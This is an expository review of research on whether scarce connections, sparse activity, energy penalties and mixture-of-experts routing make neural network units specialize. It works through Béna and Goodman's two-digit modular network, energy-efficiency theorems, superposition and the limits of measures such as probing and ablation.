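# Connection and activation sparsity as constraints that force neural network units to specialize

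## What specialization means and which resources can be made scarce

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple computing units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and outputs the result. A weight of exactly zero is equivalent to no connection. The units form layers, and each layer feeds the next. In a recurrent network, a layer also feeds back into itself over several time steps. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them to lower the *training loss*, a number that grows with the network's errors on its training examples.

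Nothing in ordinary training assigns a particular job to a particular unit, and training often spreads one job over many units and gives one unit a share in many jobs. Researchers studying sparsity test whether a shortage of connections, active units or energy leads each part of the network to take on its own subtask. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) describes the intuition that abundant resources leave no incentive to economize. The idea comes from biology, where neurons and the wiring between them take energy to build and run. One hypothesis is that the brain's division into regions is a by-product of evolutionary pressure to save that energy.

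### A network that reads two digits

In Béna and Goodman's small test case, a network receives pictures of two handwritten digits and must name one of them. If both digits are odd or both are even, the answer is one digit, and otherwise it is the other. The network has two *modules*, where a module is any group of units treated as a single part. Each module is a small recurrent network with dense internal connections and some connections to the other module. In the simplest version, each module receives only one of the pictures.

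The modules can solve the task with little communication if each recognizes its own digit and sends its partner a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. Modules that work this way are specialized. *Functional specialization* is the degree to which a unit or module serves one subtask and not the others. The network can also reach the right answer if the modules exchange so much information that each ends up with both digits, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the two solutions.

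### Who connects to whom, and who does what

*Structural modularity* is the degree to which connections lie within modules rather than between them. Researchers often measure it with a number, Q, which compares the wiring with a random rewiring of the same units. For two equal modules, Q ranges from 0, when every possible connection is present, to 0.5, when no connection links the two modules.

Béna and Goodman found that modules specialized only weakly even at Q above 0.4, although each received its own picture, and that specialization rose sharply only close to the maximum Q. This is less surprising given that about one in nine of the possible cross-connections remains at Q = 0.4. With 25 units per module, that is roughly 70 connections in each direction, for a message that needs one bit. In the 2021 preprint of the same study, Béna and Goodman concluded that a designer who wants specialization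 needs either very sparse connections or some other method.

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, report a similar gap between structure and function in an image classifier with 100 classes. They trained one version of the network with a penalty that concentrated its weights inside preset groups of units. Knowing which of four groups responded most strongly still gave almost no information about the class of the image. The mutual information between group and class was 0.049 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.036 in an ordinary network. Training that made the groups compete for inputs raised it to 0.649.

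Modules can also divide up functions without being separated in the wiring. Suppose the two-digit network has every possible cross-connection, so that Q is 0, but training has set the weights so that only parity gets across. Each module then does its own job, but Q is still 0 because it depends only on which connections exist, not on what they carry. Something similar seems to happen in trained language models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the 0.1 percent of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, that contributed most to each of several task domains. In every domain, disabling that domain's neurons reduced accuracy more than disabling other domains' neurons.

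### Units that respond to several things

A single unit is often harder to describe than the groups discussed so far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Such a unit is called *polysemantic*, while a *monosemantic* unit responds to one concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a unit polysemantic only if it responds to two concepts and changing its activity also changes the network's behavior on both.

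One explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is some property of the input, such as "is red", and a layer has one dimension per unit. The standard source for the hypothesis is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with a layer of two units that stores three colors. Red, green and blue are three arrows in the plane, 120 degrees apart, so each color has its own direction without having a unit to itself.

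A color's reading is how far the layer's activity points along that color's arrow. With red alone, the readings are 1 for red and −½ for green and blue, so setting negative readings to zero recovers the correct values. With red and green together, each of their readings is only ½. With all three on, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0. This is called *interference*. Superposition suits rare features because two features that almost never occur together rarely interfere.

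Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features with orthogonal directions can still produce polysemantic units if those directions are rotated away from the axes that the units define. For example, if two features in a two-dimensional space are each spread over both units, then each unit responds to both features.

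Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tested whether they could disable one task without harming another. A score of 0 means no selective damage. In networks with the common tanh nonlinearity, removing groups of units scored 0.00. Removing groups of directions found by a rotation scored 0.37, and removing those found by a more flexible linear map scored 0.47. In networks with a softplus nonlinearity, removing groups of units scored 0.59. So the tanh networks had divided the work among directions rather than units. Most of the limits below act on individual units and weights, so they may work partly by aligning an existing division with the units, where people can find it.

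### What can run short

Six resources come up in this research. They are easy to run together because "sparse" can describe nearly all of them.

| Scarce resource | What the limit does | In the two-digit network |
|---|---|---|
| Connections between modules | Only a fraction *p* of the possible cross-connections exists | A few connections carry everything a module gets from its partner |
| Weights overall (*weight sparsity*) | Most weights are exactly zero, inside modules as well | Each unit reads from a handful of others |
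| Active units (*activation sparsity*) | Most units are silent on any given input | A 7 and a 3 activate different small sets of units |
| Energy (*energy penalty*) | The training loss charges for the size of activities or weights | Activity survives only where it reduces errors by more than it costs |
| Module size | Each module has few units | One module is too small to recognize both digits |
| Experts per token (*expert sparsity*) | A router runs a few of many subnetworks | Each picture goes to one or two of many modules |

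Weight sparsity removes connections permanently, while activation sparsity keeps units inactive only for the current input. A network with very few connections can still have every unit active all the time, and a fully connected network can have most of its units inactive. Unlike both, an energy penalty sets no fixed limit, so its effect depends on how large it is relative to the accuracy the network would lose by using less energy. The number of connections between modules limits how much information a module can get from its partner, while module size limits what it can compute from the information it has.

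Expert sparsity is specific to one design, the *mixture-of-experts* layer. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an ordinary model, every token passes through the same large block of units in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with many parallel blocks, called experts. For each token, a small router scores all the experts, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), has 128 experts in each layer and runs 8 per token, so each token uses about 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters.

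Developers usually choose a mixture of experts because it lets a model grow without more computation per token. Without intervention, training tends to favor a few experts and leave the others undertrained, as *RouterInterp* (2026) explains. Developers counter this with *load balancing*, any rule that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) shows that tokens with similar internal representations must get similar experts because the router is a linear map. A clear routing pattern is therefore not by itself evidence that an expert has specialized in a subject.

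### Measuring specialization

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in the two-digit network with probing, ablation and correlation, and all three showed the same trend. Measures agree less in other networks, and each family of measures has its own sources of error.

In *probing*, the experimenter freezes the trained network and trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property from the activity of one part. If a probe can predict the first digit but not the second from a module's activity, the module looks specialized. However, a probe can detect information that the network never uses, and this risk grows with the probe's complexity, as the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses. Barez and colleagues advise using simple probes and comparing them with the same probes trained on random labels.

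*Ablation* tests more directly whether the network uses a part, by switching the part off or fixing it at its average value and measuring what the network loses. The most convincing outcome is a double dissociation, in which losing one module harms only recognition of the first digit and losing its partner harms only recognition of the second. Redundancy can hide a module's role, because if both modules can recognize the first digit, removing either one does little harm and neither appears responsible. The result can also depend on how the part is switched off, since forcing activity to zero can put the network in a state that never occurred in training. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* mainly replaced a part's activity with its activity on an alternative input, which avoids this problem, and found the same pattern with zeros and with averages.

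*Correlation of activity* requires no intervention. The experimenter holds the first digit fixed, varies the second, and checks how similar a module's activity remains. Like other correlations, this measure does not establish causation. To illustrate this, Béna and Goodman borrow Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson's example of a picture of a car's speedometer, which gives the speed but explains little about what moves the car.

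Researchers often measure specialization in networks with many modules or experts by the *mutual information* between the class of the input and the part that responds most or does best, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other. In *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026) use a version scaled from 0 to 1 and warn that it can come close to 1 when a single network handles almost everything. Suppose six networks face six equally common kinds of image, and one network is best on five kinds and another on the sixth. The score is 1, even though the other four networks are not best on any kind. They therefore also report *utilization*, which measures how evenly the work is spread and would be about 0.25 out of 1 in this example.

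Raw counts can also mislead, because an expert may receive the word "the" very often only because the word is common. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) therefore compares each expert with the average for its layer. It also scores what an expert receives separately from what its output promotes.

The last measure is *circuit size*. A circuit is the subset of units and connections that carries out one behavior, and a small circuit suggests that the behavior is localized in the network. But a circuit may also be small because it is incomplete. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behavior. The units in a small circuit may also contribute to other behaviors.

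A claim of specialization that rests on one measure deserves some suspicion, because two measures can give very different results. In Rossigneux and Haroun's image classifiers, competitive training made the groups about 18 times as informative as those of an ordinary network, as measured by mutual information. They also removed each group in turn and compared the damage to the classes for which it was dominant with the damage to all other classes. In the same layer, the difference was 11.0 percentage points for the competitive network and 10.6 for the ordinary one. Any group that responds strongly to a class probably matters somewhat more to that class, whether or not it has specialized.

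### Why people want specialized parts

If the two-digit network has specialized modules and keeps misreading the second digit, an engineer can look for the fault in the module that handles that digit. Specialization also makes it feasible to remove an unwanted ability without damaging the others. A module that works independently can be run without the rest of the network, which saves computation.

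A network can have some of these benefits without the others. In a control experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun kept all groups active during training while still rewarding them for dividing up the inputs. The groups came to favor particular classes, but they performed unreliably when run one at a time because each had learned to depend on the others. Barez and colleagues also caution that locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over it.

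Scarcity can also reduce accuracy. In Béna and Goodman's two-digit task, accuracy rose as connections between the modules were added, while specialization fell. How severe does scarcity have to be before the parts of a network specialize, and can a network that constrained still perform about as well as an unconstrained one?

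## Theory: when energy and sparsity penalties favour specialized units

Suppose a layer of a network has to carry two independent variables, x and y, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. With two units, one can carry x and the other y, or each can carry a mixture, with (x + y)/√2 in one unit and (x − y)/√2 in the other. The mixed code is the separate code rotated by 45 degrees. Both codes hold the same information, and the next layer can recover x and y from either with weights of the same total size, so training for accuracy alone does not favour specialized units.

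In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that an energy penalty favours specialized units, provided that activity cannot be negative. Firing rates in the brain cannot fall below zero. Neither can the activity of units in many artificial networks, because they apply the rectified linear function (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero.

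### Why a mixed unit costs more energy

A non-negative unit can represent a variable that is sometimes negative only by adding a constant offset large enough to keep the sum at zero or above. This offset uses energy on every input.

Let the energy of a code be the average squared activity of each unit, summed over the units. For one unit, that average equals the variance of its activity plus the square of its mean, and here the mean is the offset. The variance of x is 1/3. A unit that carries x alone needs an offset of 1, because x can fall to −1, so two such units have a total energy of 2(1/3 + 1) = 2.67. The mixture (x + y)/√2 also has a variance of 1/3, but it needs an offset of √2, because it falls to −√2 when x and y are both −1, however rarely that happens. Two mixed units therefore have a total energy of 2(1/3 + 2) = 4.67, which is 75 percent more.

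The theorem covers any number of independent variables that share a variance σ² and a range from −a to a. Let M_jk be the strength with which unit j carries variable k, and let C be the total variance of the layer's activity. With the smallest offsets that keep activity non-negative, the energy is

(1 + a²/σ²) · C + a² · Σ |M_jk| · |M_jl|

where the sum runs over every unit j and every ordered pair of different variables k and l. The theorem holds C fixed, since otherwise the cheapest layer would be a silent one. Only the second term is then left to minimize, and it reaches zero exactly when no unit carries more than one variable. In the example above, the first term is 2.67 for both codes and the mixed code's extra 2.00 comes from the second.

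A companion theorem replaces the fixed variance with a more natural requirement, that the next layer reconstruct the data exactly using weights of a fixed total size. The theorem applies even if the network receives only blends of the variables, as long as the blending keeps their directions at right angles and equally strong.

Neither theorem limits how many units carry the same variable. Four copies of a unit, each at half the activity, incur exactly the same energy penalty as the original. This kind of penalty discourages mixing but not redundancy, so ablating one specialized unit might still do little harm.

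Whittington and colleagues also trained networks to check the result. With one hidden layer and six independent variables, the units specialized only if the network had all three constraints: non-negative activity, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights. In networks with five hidden layers and nonlinearly distorted inputs, units in the early layers stayed mixed and those in the later layers specialized. That fits the theory, which concerns variables that a layer represents linearly, because early layers that are still undoing the distortion do not yet represent the variables that way.

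### Variables that never reach their extremes together

The mixed code needed more energy because x and y could both be −1 at once. Suppose instead that |x| + |y| is never more than 1, and that all pairs within this limit are equally likely. The possible pairs now fill a diamond instead of a square. Each variable can still reach −1 alone, so a unit that carries one variable still needs an offset of 1. The variance of each variable drops to 1/6, so the separate code uses 2(1/6 + 1) = 2.33 units of energy. The mixtures never fall below −1/√2, so each mixed unit needs an offset of only 1/√2, and the mixed code uses less energy, 2(1/6 + 1/2) = 1.33.

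x and y are uncorrelated in both cases. What differs is the set of combinations that can occur, and Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, turned this into an exact condition for any dataset. For two variables with mean zero, each with its sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum, the cheapest linear code has one variable per unit if and only if every possible mixture ax + by satisfies

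(min(ax + by))² + 2ab · cov(x, y) > a² · (min x)² + b² · (min y)²

where a and b are not zero and cov is the covariance. Apart from the covariance term, this compares the squared offset of one mixed unit with the summed squared offsets of two separate ones. With a = b = 1, the square gives 4 > 2 and passes, while the diamond gives 1 > 2 and fails.

Removing a small part of the data can change which code is best. If the four corners of the square are missing, so that |x| + |y| stays below some cap, the mixed code is best once the cap is under √2, where only about 17 percent of the square is gone. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point switched the best code from separate to mixed. A standard measure of statistical dependence between the variables did not predict which datasets would produce specialized units.

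Dorrell and colleagues also tested the idea in a nonlinear network. Its input was an image with a single lit pixel, and it had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in ("where") and which of nine positions it occupied within that region ("what"). With ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights, the hidden layer formed separate units for what and where when the two were independent, but it did not do so without these constraints. When extreme combinations of what and where were removed from the training data, the units became increasingly mixed. Removing combinations along the diagonal changed the data more drastically but did not cause mixing. Correlations that left all the extreme combinations possible caused less mixing than removing those combinations.

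A second experiment shows how correlated two variables can be while separate units still represent them. A linear recurrent network had to track its position in a room and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the others it was always in one of two places. The units for position and reward stayed separate as the share of rooms with only two reward places grew, and mixed only when every room was of that kind.

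The theory requires perfect reconstruction, so making the whole energy penalty ten times larger or smaller does not change which code minimizes it. The balance between the activity and weight penalties does not affect the condition for specialization either. A penalty of any strength therefore favors specialization if, and only if, the data have the right range. Real training, however, trades energy against errors. Dorrell and colleagues found that a network allowed to make some errors ignores very rare combinations, so a corner that the data almost never reach may count as missing.

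### Nonlinear codes avoid the offset

Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof of the reconstruction theorem as first published, and the corrected paper restricts the theorem to codes that are linear in the variables. It also gives a counterexample to the original version, in which four units encode x and y. One unit carries (x + y)/√2 when that mixture is positive and is silent otherwise. A second carries the mixture's absolute value when it is negative. The other two do the same for (x − y)/√2.

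None of these units needs an offset, because each outputs zero when the value is in the other half of the range. The code's energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with read-out weights of the same size. Every unit still responds to both variables. The same calculation gives 2/3 for splitting x and y themselves into positive and negative halves, so the energy penalty no longer favors either arrangement.

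This is a serious gap because ReLU units can form such codes. For ordinary nonlinear networks, the evidence that energy penalties produce specialized units comes from the training experiments, not the proof.

*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) shows that the sparsity of a variable determines whether splitting it between two units saves energy. Splitting saves energy when the variable is rarely near its resting value, as in the retina, where some cells respond to increases in light and others to decreases. A single unit is better for a variable that is usually at rest. The paper also extends the range condition to inputs in which the directions of two variables overlap. The weight penalty then pushes their internal codes to overlap as well, which can make a network mix variables that it would otherwise separate. In some cases it has the opposite effect.

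### Sparsity penalties depend on the data

Whittington and colleagues tested whether sparsity could explain these results, since ReLU units are often inactive. They trained their one-layer networks with a penalty on the absolute value of activity, the usual way to encourage activation sparsity, but the units did not specialize at any strength they tried. A penalty that encouraged weight sparsity did not make them specialize either.

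The table shows why by comparing the separate and mixed codes for the two-variable example under both penalties. "Signed" units can have negative activity, so they need no offset.

| Units | Penalty on activity | Data | Separate code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative | Squared | Uniform on the square | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Non-negative | Absolute value | Uniform on the square | 2.00 | 2.83 |
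| Signed | Squared | Uniform on the square | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Signed | Absolute value | Uniform on the square | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Signed | Absolute value | Exactly one variable is ±1, the other 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

For signed units, a squared penalty depends only on how far the layer's activity is from zero, which rotation does not change. An absolute-value penalty also depends on direction. At a given distance from zero, it is lowest when only one unit is active and highest when the units are equally active. At the corners of the square, x and y are both large. Rotating by 45 degrees moves the corners onto the axes, where only one unit is active, so mixing the variables slightly lowers the average penalty. If only one variable is nonzero at a time, a code with a separate unit for each variable already has one active unit per input, and rotation raises the penalty by spreading the activity over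 two.

Most data lie between these extremes. Suppose each variable is zero some of the time, independently of the other, and uniform between −1 and 1 the rest of the time. The separate code has the lower penalty when each variable is zero on more than about 12 percent of inputs. So a sparsity penalty can favor specialized units, but only when the variables themselves are sparse.

Whittington and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained networks. They gave an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, six categories, only one of which was present at a time. With these inputs, both the sparsity penalty and their own three constraints produced units that each responded to a single category.

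If activity cannot be negative, an absolute-value penalty favors the separate code even for uniform data, because each unit's average activity then equals its offset (second row of the table). Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues showed that the range result also holds for activity penalties other than the squared one. In these linear problems, the variables separate because activity is both nonnegative and penalized, whether or not many units are inactive.

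### Energy penalties in trained recurrent networks

The theorems apply to variables specified in advance. Several groups have instead trained recurrent networks to save energy and then looked at what the units did.

Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks on sequences of ten handwritten digits in numerical order. Each of the 784 units received the brightness of one pixel through a fixed connection, so the network could not learn to ignore the pictures. Training changed only the connections between units, and its only goal was to minimize the average size of each unit's total input before the ReLU.

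The networks learned to anticipate the next digit and cancel it with inhibition. This follows from the loss, because the total input is smallest when the signals from other units equal the negative of the incoming picture. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing this quantity is equivalent to predicting the input. The division of labor between units is more informative, because the loss does not require it. On average, 16.7 units acted as prediction units, which stayed consistently active or inhibited for particular digits late in a sequence. Another 552 acted as error units, whose response changed when an unexpected digit appeared.

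Ablation supports the label "prediction unit". Without these units, the network could no longer sharpen its predictions as a sequence went on, and its energy use stopped falling. Ablating the same number of other units had little effect. The label "error unit" is weaker evidence of specialization because it applies to about 70 percent of the network and requires only a detectable difference in response.

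Prediction units formed mostly at the edges of the picture, where pixels are almost always black. When Ali and colleagues added spare units that received no pixel, the prediction units formed among those, so prediction developed in units with little or no input to process. Networks of 3,072 units trained on color photographs of ten kinds of object, instead of digits, developed far fewer specialized units, averaging 1.8 for prediction and 179.2 for errors. Ablation still had effects similar to those in the digit networks.

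The results also depended on what was penalized. Penalizing only the units' output reduced activity, but it did so through strong inhibitory connections that suppressed units indiscriminately. The network's predictions were imprecise, and its total energy use was higher once the energy needed to transmit signals through those connections was included. Adding a weight penalty brought the total down to a competitive level, but the inhibition remained broad.

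*Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* (Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann, 2025) used the same penalty in a harder setting. The network received a photograph as a sequence of small patches, similar to what an eye sees as it moves around a scene, along with the direction and length of each movement. The eye's position in the scene helps to predict the next patch, and the network computed this position by adding up the movements. A linear probe could read the horizontal and vertical position from the network's units with R² values of 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 would be perfect.

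Ablating the 22 of 4,096 units that contributed most to this reading raised energy use significantly and reduced the correlation between the network's inhibition and the next patch from 0.46 to 0.05. Ablating 22 random units made no notable difference. This comparison may somewhat overstate the importance of the position units, because they were more active than average, and removing any 22 highly active units might do more damage than removing random ones. Networks that Nortmann and colleagues trained to recognize objects, or to give similar responses to patches of the same scene, did not develop this code for position. But their whole training objective was different, not just whether activity was penalized.

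Training the same network on the same task with and without an energy penalty shows more cleanly how the penalty affects accuracy. Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, did this with units that communicate in brief pulses, as biological neurons do. They penalized the difference between two voltages inside each unit, one driven mainly by the layer below and the other by the layer above. On handwritten digits, the error rate rose from 1.83 percent without the penalty to 2.41 percent with it, averaged over ten networks each. Stronger penalties further reduced both the number of pulses and the accuracy. The penalized networks could reconstruct an expected digit from feedback alone, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether individual units had specialized.

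According to the mathematical analysis in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* (2025), a stronger penalty on firing rates should lower a recurrent network's performance and weaken its coding of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant information. A heavy enough penalty would then remove signals that specialized units are supposed to carry.

### When there are more features than units

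In both theorems, the layer has at least as many units as variables. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied the opposite case in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their small network multiplies a list of n features by a matrix W to compress it into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. To reconstruct the list, it multiplies the compressed version by the transpose of W, adds an offset to each output and applies a ReLU. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

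The smallest version has two features and one unit. The unit can serve only the first feature, in which case the network outputs the same value for the second every time. Or it can serve both, with a weight of +1 for the first and −1 for the second. If only the first feature is present, the unit's activity is positive, and the ReLU sets the negative output for the second to zero. The reverse happens when only the second is present, so the reconstruction fails only when both are. If each feature is present 10 percent of the time, the average squared error is 0.031 for the dedicated unit and 0.003 for the shared one. The shared unit has the lower error whenever each feature is present less than about 57 percent of the time.

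Sparse variables tend to get one unit each when activity is penalized and units are plentiful, but they tend to share units when units are scarce. Limiting a layer's size can therefore work against the specialization that an energy penalty encourages.

In the dense version of the toy model, small changes in how rare or important a feature is can cause abrupt switches between ignoring it, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) turned the same small network into a mixture of experts, each with its own compression matrix, and found that these transitions became more gradual.

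In their main comparison, Chaudhari and colleagues used 100 equally important features and models with 20 dimensions in total. The dense model had all 20 dimensions in one block, while the others had 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 experts with 2, or 20 experts with 1, and ran 1, 2 and 5 experts per input respectively. They counted the features stored per dimension, where anything above 1 indicates superposition. The dense model scored highest, and the score fell towards 1 as the number of experts rose.

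Part of that trend may come from how the score is defined. It weights the experts by router weights that add up to 1, then also divides by the number of experts active per input. Models with more active experts would therefore score lower whatever they had learned, and in this comparison those models also have more experts in total. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the dense model and the one with 4 experts, because only one expert is active there.

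The models with less superposition had higher reconstruction loss than the dense model at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew, but did not close. The dense model also used all 20 dimensions on every input, while the others used 4 or 5, so the comparison controls for model size but not for computation.

Chaudhari and colleagues call the models with experts more "monosemantic", but they mean only that the features overlap less. Units can be polysemantic without superposition, so this result does not show that single units inside an expert respond to single concepts.

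Whole experts also specialized only partly. The researchers trained 100 models with 10 experts each from random starting weights and looked for features that an expert stored with almost no overlap with other features. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 had no such feature and 387 had exactly one. The router sent about 10 percent of all inputs to an expert with one such feature. This share rose to 18 percent when the feature was present among others, and to 67 percent when it was the only one present. Starting the router with a preassigned set of features for each expert reduced the number of experts without such a feature from 461 to 335.

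In principle, enough experts can remove superposition without losing accuracy. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a construction with a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features and up to five present at a time, it would need about 75 million experts.

### From small problems to large models

The energy theorems assume that the codes being compared are equally accurate, so they cannot show whether specialization makes a network perform worse. The toy models allow errors, but their loss in reconstructing random numbers is weak evidence about the loss in predicting text. Chaudhari and colleagues list what their models leave out, including attention (the mechanism by which language models combine information from different tokens), computation in several steps and realistic data.

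The theorems also identify the code with the lowest penalty, but they don't show that training will find it. Training did find it in the small linear networks of Whittington and colleagues, but a large model trains with many other pressures on its weights, and its data contain far more variables than it has units in a layer. Many language models also use activation functions that allow negative outputs, which removes the requirement that outputs be nonnegative, and that requirement is why mixing variables in one unit increased the penalty.

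Even if a model met every assumption, this would be hard to confirm, because checking the range condition requires a list of the variables and the extreme values they reach together. The experimenter writes that list for a network that reports a pixel's position, but nobody has one for a language model. Researchers hope to use specialized units largely to help find those variables.

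## Small networks: two modules joined by few connections

An experimenter who designs a small task knows its variables in advance and can limit one resource without changing the others. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman built the network that reads two digits for this purpose. They first described it in a 2021 preprint, originally titled *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, with 100 units per module. The published version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used 25 units per module for its main result. It also varied the size of the modules, the arrangement of inputs and outputs, and the relation between the two digits.

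### The task and the network

If D₁ and D₂ are the two digits, and σ is 0 when their parities match and 1 when they differ, the right answer is

(1 − σ) · D₁ + σ · D₂

The correct answer is D₁ when the two digits have the same parity and D₂ when they don't, so a 3 and a 7 give 3, while a 3 and an 8 give 8. This rule slightly favors D₂, because when both pictures show the same digit, the answer is D₁ but D₂ has the same value. With ten equally common digits, D₂ is therefore correct on 60 percent of pairs and D₁ on 50 percent. Béna and Goodman corrected for this by also training the networks on the reverse rule.

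Each module needs only one bit from its partner, the parity of the partner's digit. Identifying one of ten digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so a module that receives its partner's whole digit gets far more information than the task requires. The experiment depends on this gap, because if the task required both modules to have both digits, no working network could keep them specialized.

Each module is a single recurrent layer. At every time step, a unit adds up signals from the picture, from the units in its own module and from any units in the other module that connect to it. In the preprint, each unit then applies tanh to this sum, which keeps its activity between −1 and 1, and the network runs for five steps. The 2025 networks run for two to five steps. In most experiments, the pictures stay on throughout.

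In the main 2025 experiment, each module has its own readout, a final layer that scores every possible answer. The network's answer comes from whichever module produces the highest score. Only that module's readout enters the training loss, so the error reaches the other module only through the connections between them. Béna and Goodman chose this to keep the modules from interacting anywhere else.

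The preprint uses Deep R to train the sparse connections, which keeps their number constant but lets their locations change during training. Each connection has a fixed sign, and when training pushes its weight past zero, Deep R removes it and adds another at a random location. Being able to move connections matters when there are only a handful, because a fixed random choice could easily link units that carry no useful information.

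### How the experiment scores specialization

Béna and Goodman based their measures on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules, as later authors refined it. In that account, a module carries out only part of a larger function, responds only to certain kinds of input, has limited access to information outside itself, and can fail without disturbing other modules.

Each measure starts from a number M(m, k), which expresses how strongly module m is linked to digit k. Its lowest meaningful value, b, stands for no link at all, and 1 stands for a perfect link. Three steps turn these numbers into one score for the network:

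M̄(m, k) = (M(m, k) − b) / (1 − b)

F(m) = M̄(m, 1) − M̄(m, 2)

F = |F(1) − F(2)| / 2

The first step rescales the link so that 0 means no link. The second compares a module's links to the two digits, and the third compares the two modules. F is 1 if each module is linked to only one digit and the two modules are linked to different digits. F is 0 if the modules have the same preference, however strong, because two modules that both process the first digit have not divided the task.

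For *probing*, M is the probe's accuracy in identifying one digit from one module's output, and b is 0.1, the accuracy of guessing among ten digits. Suppose the probe's accuracy is 95 percent for a module's own digit and 30 percent for the other module's digit. The rescaled values are 0.94 and 0.22, so F(m) is 0.72. If the other module has the same accuracies for its own digit and its partner's, F for the whole network is also 0.72.

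For *ablation*, the experimenters freeze the network and train a new readout to classify both digits from both modules together. Then they silence one module and measure how much accuracy falls on each digit. For *correlation*, M is the correlation of the module's activity across pairs of inputs that share digit k, and b is the average correlation over all pairs.

This kind of ablation is weaker evidence than the usual kind because it shows where a newly trained readout finds each digit, which may differ from where the original network gets its answer. All three measures therefore depend on what information a module's activity contains, which may partly explain why they agree.

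The perfect one-bit solution would score 0.89 on probing. A module that receives only the parity of its partner's digit can narrow that digit to five possibilities, so a probe could identify it 20 percent of the time. That accuracy rescales to 0.11, which is subtracted from 1 to give the score. Only modules that receive nothing from each other can score 1, so a very high score may mean that the modules have stopped exchanging information.

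The preprint used the same correlation measure as the published paper, but its other two measures differed. Its "bottleneck" measure resembled probing in that it retrained a readout to name each digit from one module. The third measure used weight masks, a technique from earlier work by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber. It freezes the trained weights, learns which of them are enough to recognize one digit, and then checks which module contains them. The published paper replaced the weight masks with ablation.

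### From the connection fraction to Q

Two modules of n units each have n² possible connections in each direction, so the connection fraction *p* ranges from 1/n² (one connection each way) to 1.

Q follows from p in two steps. The modules are dense inside, so they contain 2n² internal connections, and another 2pn² run between them. The share that lies inside modules is then 1/(1 + p). A random rewiring that left every unit with the same number of connections would put half of them inside. Q is the difference:

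Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

With p = 0.11, this is 0.89/2.22, or 0.40. With p = 0.01, it is 0.99/2.02, or 0.49.

| Connection fraction p | Q | Connections each way, 25-unit modules | Connections each way, 100-unit modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 625 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | about 312 | 5,000 |
| 0.11 | 0.40 | about 69 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | about 6 | 100 |
| 0.0016 | 0.498 | 1 | 16 |

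Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structural modularity, but they used it because research on the brain's wiring relies on it widely.

### Is there a threshold?

In the preprint, the bottleneck and correlation measures rose only when p was below 0.01, which for 100-unit modules means fewer than 100 connections each way. The weight-mask measure began to rise at a p of about 0.11. The effect had the same direction on every measure, but its starting point differed more than tenfold, so any threshold here depends partly on the measure used.

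The 2025 measures also appear to have a threshold, rising sharply only near the maximum Q, but some of the sharpness comes from plotting them against Q. When p is small, Q is almost exactly 0.5 − p. Every network with p below 0.01 therefore has a Q between 0.49 and 0.50, the top 2 percent of Q's range, even though with 100-unit modules these networks can have anywhere from 1 to 99 connections in each direction.

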